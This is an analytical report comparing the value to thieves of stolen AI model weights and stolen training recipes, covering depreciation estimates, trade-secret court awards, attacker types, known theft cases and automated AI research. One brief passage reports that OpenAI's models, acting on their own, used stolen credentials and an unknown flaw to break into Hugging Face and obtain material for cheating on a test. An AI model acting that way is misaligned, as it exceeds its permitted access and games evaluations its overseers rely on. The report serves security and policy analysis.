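The monetary value of a stolen asset depends on how much it benefits the thief each year and how quickly that benefit fades. Economists have estimated how fast companies' research loses value, and courts have valued stolen trade secrets. On a simple reading, both sets of estimates favour algorithmic secrets over weights, but the economists studied industries that change more slowly than AI, and courts often start from the owner's loss, which can be very different from the thief's gain.

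### How fast research loses its value

Knowledge doesn't wear out the way a machine does, but a company still earns less from an invention over time. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, give two reasons: competitors learn how to copy the invention, and newer inventions replace it.

They measured this decline using patent records. In several European countries, a patent's owner had to pay a fee every year to keep it in force, and the fee rose as the patent aged. It made sense to pay only while the year's revenue from the invention covered the fee. If revenue starts at R and falls at rate δ, while the fee starts at F and rises at rate g, the owner stops paying after

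t = ln(R / F) / (g + δ)

years. Suppose revenue starts at eight times the fee, which rises 10% a year. If revenue falls 25% a year, the owner gives up the patent after about six years. If it falls only 5% a year, the owner keeps paying for 14. The share of patents that owners renew at each age therefore shows how fast revenue falls, after allowing for the fact that some patents start out far more valuable than others.

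Pakes and Schankerman estimated that revenue from patents in force in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland in the 1930s fell 25% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 36%. Earlier economists had assumed a decline of at most 10% a year. A survey of about 35 companies also pointed to a high rate. The companies considered most of their research virtually obsolete after eight to eleven years. If revenue had fallen only 5% a year, that research would still have been earning more than half its original revenue.

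Li and Hall (2020), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, instead used a model of how companies invest in research to make a profit. A company that expects the profits from its research to fade quickly has less reason to spend on it, so its spending is evidence of how fast those profits fade. Using US data from 1987 to 2007, they found that depreciation rates vary between high-tech industries but are generally above the traditionally assumed 15%. *Investment, depreciation and obsolescence of R&D* gives still higher averages for 1978 to 2014.

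Government statisticians need depreciation rates because they count research as an investment and have to estimate how much of its value remains. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis assumed a 15% rate for all business research in its trial accounts of 2006, then chose separate rates for different industries in 2007.

| Source | Research covered | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2006 | All business research | 15% |
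| Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2007 | Computers and electronics | 16.5% |
| Pakes and Schankerman | Patents in four European countries | 25% |
| *Investment, depreciation and obsolescence of R&D* | Software | 31.5% |
| *Investment, depreciation and obsolescence of R&D* | Semiconductors | 42% |

Even at a depreciation rate of 42% a year, research takes about 15 months to lose half its value. Stolen weights lose value much faster, since free models usually catch up within four to nine months. Recipes may also lose value faster. In the earlier example, half of a stolen recipe's remaining advantage becomes public each year, which is faster than any rate in the table.

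### Losing an advantage or losing usefulness

All these rates measure private depreciation, which is how fast the owner's earnings from its knowledge decline. Social obsolescence, when the knowledge is no longer useful to anyone, can take much longer. Google published the transformer in 2017, for example, and it is still useful. A thief's advantage, like the owner's, can end long before the knowledge stops being useful.

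The patent estimates may understate how fast a secret loses value. Pakes and Schankerman note that patents can slow this loss because they give the owner a legal right to exclude imitators. A trade secret gives no protection against a competitor who discovers the same thing independently.

### What the annual benefit adds up to

Suppose an asset's benefit starts at B dollars a year and decays at a steady rate δ. If its holder discounts future money at a rate r, its present value is

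V = B / (r + δ)

The discount rate accounts for a dollar next year being worth less than a dollar today. For a benefit that halves every T years, δ is 0.69/T. The next table uses a discount rate of 10% and assumes that the benefit from stolen weights halves every four months. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how fast either asset loses value to a thief.

| How fast the recipe's benefit fades | Recipe's value, in years of initial benefit | Annual benefit the weights need to be worth as much |
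|---|---|---|
| 15% a year | 4.0 | 8.7 times the recipe's |
| 25% a year | 2.9 | 6.2 times |
| Halves every year | 1.3 | 2.7 times |
| Halves every four months | 0.46 | the same |

The weights are worth 0.46 years of their initial benefit throughout, a reasonable middle value given how quickly free models catch up. If the weights kept their full benefit until an equally good free model appeared and then lost all of it, they would be worth 0.33 years of benefit if that model took four months to appear and 0.57 years if it took seven.

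If the annual benefits are equal, the recipe is worth more than the weights in every row but the last. Changing the discount rate can't reverse this ranking. Even at a discount rate of 100% a year, a recipe that loses 15% of its value a year would be worth 2.7 times as much as the weights.

But the annual benefits are unlikely to be equal. In the earlier example, the stolen recipe was equivalent to 64,000 extra chips for the larger thief, which would cost $1.1 billion to rent for a year at $2 an hour each. If the recipe's annual benefit starts at that amount and halves every year, the recipe is worth $1.4 billion. The weights are worth more only if they initially bring in over $3.1 billion a year. For the smaller thief, with 32 chips, the recipe saves at most $1.1 million a year, so the weights are worth more if they initially bring in over $3.1 million a year, or about $15,000 for each of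 its 200 users.

Delay in using the stolen methods also lowers their value relative to the weights. If the larger thief needs six months to get the methods working, their value falls to about $950 million, which is what weights that bring in $2.1 billion a year would be worth. If the methods become public as quickly as OpenAI's reasoning method did, in a little over four months, they may lose value as fast as the weights.

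Repeated theft can reverse the ranking even when the annual benefits are equal. A thief who copies each new model for 14 months, the length of undetected access in the SolarWinds campaign, gets the full benefit throughout that time. Together with the last copy's value afterwards, that makes the weights worth 1.5 years of benefit, compared with 1.3 for a single theft of a recipe whose benefit halves every year.

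### How courts put a price on a secret

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court can award an owner its actual losses plus any unjust enrichment of the thief that those losses don't already cover. Unjust enrichment can include the development costs the thief avoided. The court can instead award a reasonable royalty. Accountants use similar methods when they estimate the income an asset will produce, look for the prices of comparable licences, or work out what it would cost to recreate the asset.

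| Measure | Stolen weights | Stolen recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's lost profit | Sales lost to a service that runs the stolen model | Sales lost because the recipe improved the rival's later models |
| Thief's unjust enrichment | Profit from using the model | Extra profit from better or cheaper models |
| Avoided development cost | The training run | The research, including failed experiments |
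| Reasonable royalty | A licence fee for the model | A licence fee for the methods |

Avoided cost is the easiest of these to calculate from public figures. On the earlier figures for DeepSeek-V3, stealing the recipe would save a thief perhaps $50 million in research. Stealing the weights would save $5.6 million for the training run if the thief already had the recipe, but could save about $56 million if it didn't, because it would otherwise have had to pay for both the research and the run.

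How to count the failures is also debatable. Suppose a developer tests ten ideas at $5 million each, for a total of $50 million, and only one works. A rival that tried the same ideas in random order and stopped at the first success would run 5.5 tests on average and spend $27.5 million. A court that relied on the developer's accounts might therefore award nearly twice what the rival could have expected to spend.

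*Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, a note by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk for the law firm Fenwick, suggests that stolen AI secrets could give a competitor an advantage worth "years and billions of dollars". The lawyers don't explain how they arrived at this, and their list of secrets includes training data as well as methods. A high development cost also doesn't prove that a thief saved that much, since the thief might otherwise have used a free model or gone without.

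A reasonable royalty is the fee the developer and the thief would have agreed to if the thief had asked for a licence. The thief would pay no more than the asset's present value to it. For weights that initially bring in $100 million a year, that value would be about $46 million on the assumptions above. The developer would want at least the value of the business it expected to lose. If that were $200 million, the two would not have reached a deal, and the court would have to come up with a fee itself.

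An owner's loss doesn't depend directly on what the thief earns. Suppose a secret earns its owner $1 billion a year, that income declines by 25% a year, and a theft raises the rate of decline to 50%. At a 10% discount rate, the secret's value to the owner falls from $2.9 billion to $1.7 billion. The owner loses $1.2 billion even if the thief publishes the secret and earns nothing.

The reverse can happen too, and American appeal courts have differed in how they treat it. In 2020, one upheld a $140 million award against Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian software company, for the research it had avoided by taking confidential information from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital software. In 2023, another threw out a $285 million award of avoided costs against Syntel, also a software company, reasoning that the owner, TriZetto, still had its secrets and that an order already barred Syntel from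 using them. The cases arose under different laws, but they show that the size of an award can depend on whether the court considers the thief's savings or the owner's loss.

### xAI's suits against an engineer and OpenAI

The most prominent dispute over AI methods ended in the trial court before anyone had to estimate their value. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes xAI's allegation that Li uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. A court temporarily barred him from working there until xAI confirmed that its information had been deleted, and OpenAI withdrew its offer.

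In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI as well. xAI said that eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession and that another of them, Jimmy Fraiture, had also copied source code. OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), responded that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received or used any of xAI's secrets.

Judge Rita Lin agreed and dismissed the complaint in February 2026, though she allowed xAI to amend it. Under California law, a company isn't liable just for possessing a secret, and courts there won't assume that new employees will inevitably use what they know. The order against Li had also weakened the case against OpenAI, because he never started work there and xAI couldn't argue that OpenAI had used his knowledge on the job.

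The amended complaint was more clearly about a training recipe. It centred on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to the news report *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, xAI claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training and wanted secrets related to Grok 4, xAI's July 2025 model. Lin found that asking candidates about their past work was routine and didn't show that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. OpenAI says it never acquired any xAI secrets.

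Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June, calling further attempts "futile", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* reports. In July, xAI filed notice of an appeal, according to MLex (2026). OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal costs, which the Act allows only if the court finds that xAI sued in bad faith. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* adds that Apple sued OpenAI that month over designs for consumer devices rather than AI methods.

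The court never considered the value of xAI's secrets, so its decisions against xAI don't mean that the secrets were worthless. But they show how hard it can be to recover the value of a stolen recipe. Even if xAI had shown that OpenAI received its code, xAI would still have had to prove that OpenAI used it. Beck Reed Riden points out that even developers often can't trace a model's abilities to particular parts of its training.

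Courts sometimes infer use from how quickly a rival develops a product. In 2019, a court granted an injunction against AllRide, a self-driving car company whose founder had allegedly taken source code from his former employer, WeRide. An expert testified that AllRide could not have developed its technology independently in the ten weeks after its founder left WeRide. That argument would be harder to make about a leading AI developer, which releases better models every few months anyway. Stolen weights might be easier to recognise, as when a user spotted signs of Kimi in Cursor's coding model.

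### Where these estimates may fail for AI

The historical rates may be a poor guide to a field in which new models set records every seven weeks or so. The patents Pakes and Schankerman studied date from the 1930s or earlier. The Bureau of Economic Analysis used a default category for software because nobody had studied how fast software loses value, according to its *BEA depreciation rates*.

The present-value formula also assumes that an asset loses value smoothly. A secret may instead keep its full value for months and then lose most of it when another developer publishes a paper. If the chance of this is constant, the formula still gives the right average. At a 50% chance each year, a secret worth $1 billion a year has an expected value of about $1.3 billion. But the secret could last two weeks or five years, so the value of any one theft could be far from the average.

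Military and intelligence uses are even harder to price because they don't produce revenue. Suppose a stolen model raises the chance of a cyberattack that would cost $100 billion by one percentage point a year. The expected harm starts at $1 billion a year. If it halves every four months as defenders fix security flaws and free models catch up, its present value is $460 million. This harm falls on the victims of the attack. The developer may have lost no customers and the attacker may have earned nothing, in which case neither lost profits nor unjust enrichment would cover the harm.

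## Which attackers gain more from weights, and which from recipes?

People often disagree about which asset is worth more because they have different thieves in mind. The table rates how much five kinds of thief would gain from obtaining either a frontier developer's newest weights or its complete training recipe. The ratings are judgements based on the earlier examples, since nobody has measured these gains.

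| Attacker | Chips | Expertise | Aim | Gain from weights | Gain from recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals and terrorists | Dozens, mostly rented | Can run a model and perhaps fine-tune it | Money or harm | High if free models can't do the job | Almost none, except by selling them |
| State with few chips | Dozens to a few thousand | Good engineers who have never trained a frontier model | Espionage, cyberattacks, weapons research | Very high | Low, except by trading them |
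| State with a near-frontier industry | Tens of thousands or more | Already trains strong models | Military and economic parity | High for some months | High, and often longer-lasting |
| Commercial competitor | Nearly as many as the victim, or more | Close to the victim's | Better products | Low, unless the model is unreleased | Moderate |
| Ideological leaker | None needed | Enough to copy the files | Publication | None directly, but large for others | None directly, but useful to other developers |

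### Why the gains differ

Criminals and terrorists have no cluster to train a model on, so they gain far more from weights than from recipes. Renting 32 chips at $2 an hour each costs about $1,500 a day, which a successful ransomware gang can afford. Weights also let them work without filters or monitoring, which matters most to anyone planning serious harm. But criminals who just want a capable model can steal access instead. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes "LLMJacking", in which hackers take over a company's access to AI models, often to resell it. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in one day. Because the victim pays for the chips, this is easier than stealing weights, at least until someone notices the charges.

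A state with few chips may have excellent hackers. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. That would pay for 50,000 AI chips at $30,000 each, but sanctions and export controls make it very hard for North Korea to buy so many. Its intelligence service could run a stolen model on a few dozen smuggled chips. With a stolen recipe, it could at most apply some of the post-training methods that need less compute to a free base model.

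A state whose companies already train strong models can use both assets. If it had fewer chips than the leader, the recipe would only help it narrow the gap, while the weights would give it the leader's model outright. It would want the weights first if it needed the best model within months, and the recipe first if it were planning several model generations ahead. The two are also more useful together, because engineers following the recipe could compare their results with the stolen model and notice mistakes sooner. Banerjee suggests a thief might get only one chance, since the developer would tighten security afterwards. That gives the state another reason to take both at once.

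A commercial competitor would find stolen weights awkward to use. It can already pay for access to a released model, and it risks discovery if it sells a copy. It can hide stolen methods more easily in its own work, and new employees often bring them from their previous jobs. Anthony Levandowski, for example, downloaded thousands of files from Google's self-driving car programme before leaving to start a company that Uber soon bought. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in 2020 and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, called his offence the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen. But a leading AI company would probably gain only moderately from another's recipe, because the top companies' models are already close in effective compute.

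An ideological leaker gains nothing directly, so the effect of a leak depends on who downloads the files. Published weights would reach every other attacker in the table, including those who could never have stolen them. A published recipe would mainly help other developers, and none of them would have it exclusively. Banerjee thinks activists are very unlikely to be able to break into a leading developer unless AI makes hacking much easier than defence. That may be true of outsiders, but an employee with access to the weights or the code could leak them without breaking in.

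### Selling what the thief can't use

Far more people could obtain a recipe than have the computing cluster needed to use it. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered human intelligence methods, such as recruiting insiders, highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. A thief without a cluster can pass the recipe to someone who has one, as Klaus Fuchs did with a bomb design he couldn't have built himself. A state with few chips might give a recipe to a better-equipped ally in return for access to the models trained with it.

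Even a recipe worth over a billion dollars to its buyer is hard to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't judge information without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. Someone selling weights can get around this by letting the buyer question the model before handing over the file, but explaining an idea as short as the Chinchilla rule gives it away. A complete training pipeline is easier to sell than a short idea, because the seller can demonstrate one part and withhold the rest.

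The buyer of a recipe also needs enough expertise to recognise a good one, which limits the market to capable developers and their governments. Weights should have more potential buyers, because a state that needs a model for espionage and can't train its own has at least as much reason to buy them as a country in the race for AGI. Banerjee, by contrast, assumes that only countries in that race would want them.

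### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly known theft of frontier weights as of December 2025, and no developer or government appears to have confirmed one between then and November 2026. Less advanced weights have leaked, including LLaMA's. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked files that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed were a compressed copy of an older model.

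The closest case in 2026 is a pair of break-ins at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. In October, hackers used an employee's credentials to enter its network, and later that month they reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. Fireworks attributed the first attack to a well-known criminal group seeking money. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* reports that the breaches compromised some customers' model weights and datasets.

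The news reports don't identify the owners of those weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, describes some of the models as only partly built. The stolen models were probably customers' own versions of open-weight models, not a leading developer's closed model. The hackers also obtained credentials and billing records, so the weights may not have been their target.

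In July, OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get secret information that would help them cheat on a test. No rival was behind the break-in, and the target was test material rather than weights or training methods.

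### What Linwei Ding took from Google

In the best-documented theft from a leading AI developer, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages about computing clusters to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the pages covered Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train and run large models.

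These documents could help a thief build a better cluster, while a training recipe helps the thief train a better model on an existing cluster. A state whose companies can't freely buy American chips might value the TPU designs highly, but would need a factory that could make the chips.

One Chinese start-up discussed making Ding its chief technology officer in June 2022, and by early 2023 he was founding another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan claimed of Google's ten-thousand-chip platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". At $30,000 each, that many chips would cost $300 million, so Ding needed backers before he could use what he had taken.

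On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the theft convictions, but described the theft in his ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, 2026).

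In September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for such a serious crime. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the owner's financial loss, so the low range suggests that the court did not find that Google had lost much. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges. Ding is appealing too, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

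The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it in October. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denies investing, and China's commerce ministry says the country's progress in AI has nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that Zhisuan developed a software platform for training AI models. It isn't publicly known how much of that platform came from Google's documents, or whether it made anyone's training cheaper.

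### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public learned of the break-in only in July 2024, from the *New York Times*.

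The newspaper reported that OpenAI had not told the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The company had kept the matter from the public because the hacker took no information about customers or partners. If OpenAI was right about who the hacker was, that person could do little with the stolen discussions except pass them on. OpenAI would have had no easy way to find out whether that happened.

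### Why so few thefts become public

Ding took technical designs, and the OpenAI hacker took discussions. Thieves may prefer such material to weights, or these thefts may just have been more likely to become public.

According to his indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google discovered the full year of uploads only after learning that he had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. A spy working for a state has no need to attract investors, and a hacker who never enters the United States has much less reason to fear an American court.

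US state laws require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data, but companies have no similar general duty to report the loss of trade secrets. Uber, a Fireworks customer, therefore had to report that the breach exposed the driving licences of 2,567 people in Massachusetts, but the public still doesn't know whose model weights the hackers reached.

The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that frontier weights are safe. Suppose thieves had copied them five times and each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that none of the thefts had become public would be

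0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

If each theft had a 50% chance of becoming public, the figure would be only 3%. Nobody knows the true chance. It may be lower for recipes than for weights, because copying two terabytes of weights can show up in a company's network logs, while a researcher explaining a method over dinner would not.

Even when a theft becomes public, outsiders seldom learn whether it helped the thief. If a rival's next model is much better, the cause could be stolen methods, distillation, published papers or the rival's own research. Economists could estimate what East Germany gained from espionage because the Stasi's database survived East Germany's collapse. No AI developer or intelligence service has published a comparable list of what it stole.

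## How does the balance change as AI systems take over AI research?

So far, a thief has needed its own researchers to build on what it stole. Once a model can do AI research, a thief with its weights can use the model as a researcher and run as many copies as its chips allow. Those who argued in 2024 that secrets mattered more for the time being made an exception for this case. They thought that if China stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, it could immediately automate its own research, even if it had been far behind, and any American lead would vanish.

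Banerjee suggests that if OpenAI had an unreleased model that made its AI research five times as fast, a country that stole the model could speed up its own research fivefold. But the speed-up also depends on how many copies of the model the developer can run and how many experiments those copies can carry out, and a thief with fewer chips can run fewer of both.

### A thief with a tenth of the leader's compute

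*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the inference compute that runs AI researchers as a separate input from the experimental compute that trains and tests models to show whether their ideas work. OpenAI's spending shows how important experimental compute can be. By one estimate the paper cites, final training runs took only 10% of the company's research compute in 2024, and nearly all the rest went to experiments.

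Suppose the leader has a million chips and the thief has 100,000. Each uses 6% of its chips to run AI researchers and 25% for experiments. These shares come from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast of how AI might develop. If each chip runs four copies, the leader has 240,000 AI researchers and the thief can have 24,000. Each side also has 1,000 human researchers, who each do as much work as one copy. Before the theft, the thief's own models are no use for research.

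Economists often combine two inputs with a formula like

R = N^a × E^(1−a)

where R is research effort, N is the number of researchers (human and AI), E is the compute for experiments and a is the weight given to labour. For a developer that minimises its costs, a equals the share of research spending that goes on researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With a at one-third, the theft multiplies the thief's workforce by 25 but its research effort by only 25^(1/3), or 2.9.

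| How labour and experiments combine | Growth in the thief's effort | Share of the leader's effort before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour has a weight of one-third | 2.9x | 1/29 | 1/10 |
| Labour has a weight of one-half | 5x | 1/49 | 1/10 |
| Every researcher needs 25 chips for experiments | none | 1/10 | 1/10 |

The thief ends up with about a tenth of the leader's research effort in every row. The theft gives it the capable AI researchers it lacked, but not the chips. In the last row, human researchers were already using all 25,000 of its experiment chips, so the AI researchers have none to work with. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. There has been one attempt to measure how well labour can replace experiments, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as inconclusive.

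With a labour weight of one-third, moving chips from experiments to AI researchers would raise the thief's effort by only about 5%, even at the best split. With a tenth of the leader's effort, the thief could still advance at more than a tenth of the leader's speed, because large research groups duplicate some of their work. If progress rises with the square root of effort, the thief advances about a third as fast as the leader. The theft would therefore erase the leader's advantage in models at first, but the leader would then start to pull ahead again.

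The recipe would leave this thief with weaker AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that capability on the Epoch index rises by 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. With the leader's methods but a tenth of its training compute, the thief's model would score

6.5 × ln(10) ≈ 15 points

lower than the leader's, which is about a year of progress at the frontier. If models had become good enough to do research only in the past year, the thief's model would not be good enough, and the weights would be far more useful to it.

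A thief with 32 chips could run 128 copies of the stolen model but would have no chips left for experiments. Automated research therefore raises the value of weights most for rivals with large clusters, who until now have had the most to gain from algorithmic secrets.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* works through such a theft in detail. In early 2026, the leading American developer, a fictional company called OpenBrain, has a model, Agent-1, that makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. China could speed up its own research by nearly as much by stealing the weights. Chinese intelligence expects only one chance to steal a model, so it has to choose between taking Agent-1 and waiting for a better one.

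In the AI 2027 scenario, China waits until February 2027 to steal the weights of Agent-2, which can triple the pace of algorithmic progress. The attackers use an insider's access to copy the weights from about 25 servers, in pieces of roughly 100 gigabytes, in under two hours. Chinese spies had already been collecting OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years, but DeepCent was still about six months behind in mid-2026. Russia also steals secrets, but has no major AI project that could use them.

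In AI 2027, DeepCent has put Agent-2 to work and trained it further six months after the theft, but its research is still only half as fast as OpenBrain's. AI 2027 attributes this mainly to compute, since China has 10% of the world's supply and OpenBrain has 20%. It also assumes that extra labour brings sharply diminishing returns. OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, provides the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed, but this makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast.

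AI 2027 gives two main reasons for not including a second theft. The first is that OpenBrain and the American government could quickly make another attempt harder and much slower to prepare. In the scenario, OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections, so that copying Agent-3, which is roughly ten terabytes, would take more than three months. The second is that China is only two or three months behind by then, so it would gain less from another theft.

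One person who commented on the scenario before its release later thought a second theft was likely after all. Models had turned out smaller than expected and got more of their ability from reinforcement learning, and a thief might be able to distil that ability without copying the whole file. The objection is reasonable because a limit on how much data can leave a building protects a small file less than a large one.

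*AI 2027* is a forecast, so it can't confirm that stolen weights would have these effects. It also says that its predictions become much less certain after 2026, and the theft takes place after that point. But the scenario illustrates the same limit as the simpler example, since the thief has the leader's model but too few chips to keep up.

### Why faster research also makes secrets more valuable

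If AI speeds up research, the leader discovers more in each month of its lead. If progress is s times as fast, the earlier formula for the value of a lead, g^L, becomes

g^(s × L)

At the normal rate of algorithmic progress, 3x a year, a two-month lead is worth 1.2x. By August 2027 in the scenario, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, whose AI systems make its algorithmic research 25 times as fast. At that speed, OpenBrain would make just over four years of normal progress in two months, so its lead would be worth nearly 100x.

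That figure is probably too high. *AI 2027* itself warns that very fast research would soon run into diminishing returns and physical limits. But even a fraction of that figure would make the leader's recent notes extremely valuable to a rival with a large cluster. A model stolen before the discoveries in those notes would become outdated within weeks, although the thief could use it to apply the new methods. Dean (2025) adds in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, that a lead in research speed can compound.

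This supports the view that a developer whose models make research ten times faster should first protect its weights against the most capable states, and soon afterwards its secrets. A thief who steals the first model that can do research gains a workforce it could not have trained. Once the leading developer has run that model for a few months, the model's discoveries may be worth as much as the model itself. Supporters accept that weight security may be less urgent if AI supplies ten times the labour but experiments or other bottlenecks keep the speedup in research well below tenfold.

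A single discovery could also make secrets worth more than weights. If someone found a way to make training a million times more efficient, the leader's training run in the earlier example would take 5 × 10²⁰ operations instead of 5 × 10²⁶, which one H100 could complete in about two weeks. Even a criminal group that stole the method could then train its own frontier model, and stealing the weights would save it almost no computing.

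Such a discovery would be worth far more than the 22,000x gain estimated for all progress from 2012 to 2023. People who take this possibility seriously point out that small experiments can help predict how a new architecture will perform at scale, so automated researchers could test many ideas with little compute. However, the largest known gains depend on scale, and a search on small models might miss similar ones.

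### Secrets held inside the weights

Stolen weights may also come to reveal algorithmic secrets. A thief can extract a developer's secrets by questioning a stolen model only if the model was trained on internal documents. Developers are more likely to train models this way as models do more AI research, because researchers then have less to explain about the company's code, experiment logs and designs.

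Banerjee mentions another route, online learning, in which a model continues to train while it is in use. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights daily with data that the previous day's version generated, including material from research tasks. A copy of such a model could hold traces of recent experiments, including failed ones, which weights normally don't reveal.

A large model's weights would have plenty of room for such secrets, since they take up terabytes, while a month's most important insights amount to about ten kilobytes of text in Dean's definition of secrets security. But a model does not store documents the way a hard drive does, so it may recall a method only vaguely or invent plausible details, and the thief would have to test its answers. Numerical settings should be easier to check than claims about why an idea failed, because the thief can try the settings in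 a small training run.

A developer can avoid much of this by letting the model look up internal documents when it needs them instead of training it on them. A thief who took only the weights would then get only what the model had learned in other ways. But the documents would still be on systems that thousands of AI agents could read, and a thief who broke into those systems could take both the weights and the documents. Meanwhile, automation may reduce the number of people who know the secrets. Dean expects the leading American company to cut the number of employees with access to its most important recent insights from about 2,000 to about 100 by the end of 2027.

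A stolen model that is capable of research could help the thief rediscover the developer's methods without any record of them. It could suggest which techniques would explain its own architecture and performance, then write the code to test them. The thief would have to run experiments that stolen records of the methods would have made unnecessary, so the model is a better substitute for those records when the thief has spare compute.

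### How much AI research do AI systems do now?

The most specific figures come from an index, introduced in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", the model can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. By August 2026, Claude had reached that level for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, it at least collaborated, doing large parts of a task under close direction.

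Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Full autonomy would mean finding a problem, deciding what to do, and developing, testing and deploying a solution without human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If each chip ran four copies, a rival with the weights could run 30,000 agents on 7,500 chips, though it would need many more chips for the agents' experiments.

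Anthropic measured the 26% figure itself, using an index that it calls a prototype and built from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

The figure also says little about speed. If it were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go only

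1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The actual speed-up could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower if people spend a lot of time checking what it does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise in the lines of code each of the company's engineers merged per day between 2024 and mid-2026, but more code doesn't necessarily mean faster research.

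OpenAI is also trying to automate its research. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI gave an update on this work in early September and said it had paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. It's unclear how large that share is now. Cunningham and colleagues note that there is almost no data on what AI companies spend on running models for their own research.

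Outside researchers are cautious about such evidence. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks, the main source of data, may not reflect automation in practice. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the existing evidence is insufficient for forecasting where automated research is heading. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

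### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Better models can speed up research, which leads to better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating progress without any more people or chips. In their model, it does so when

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

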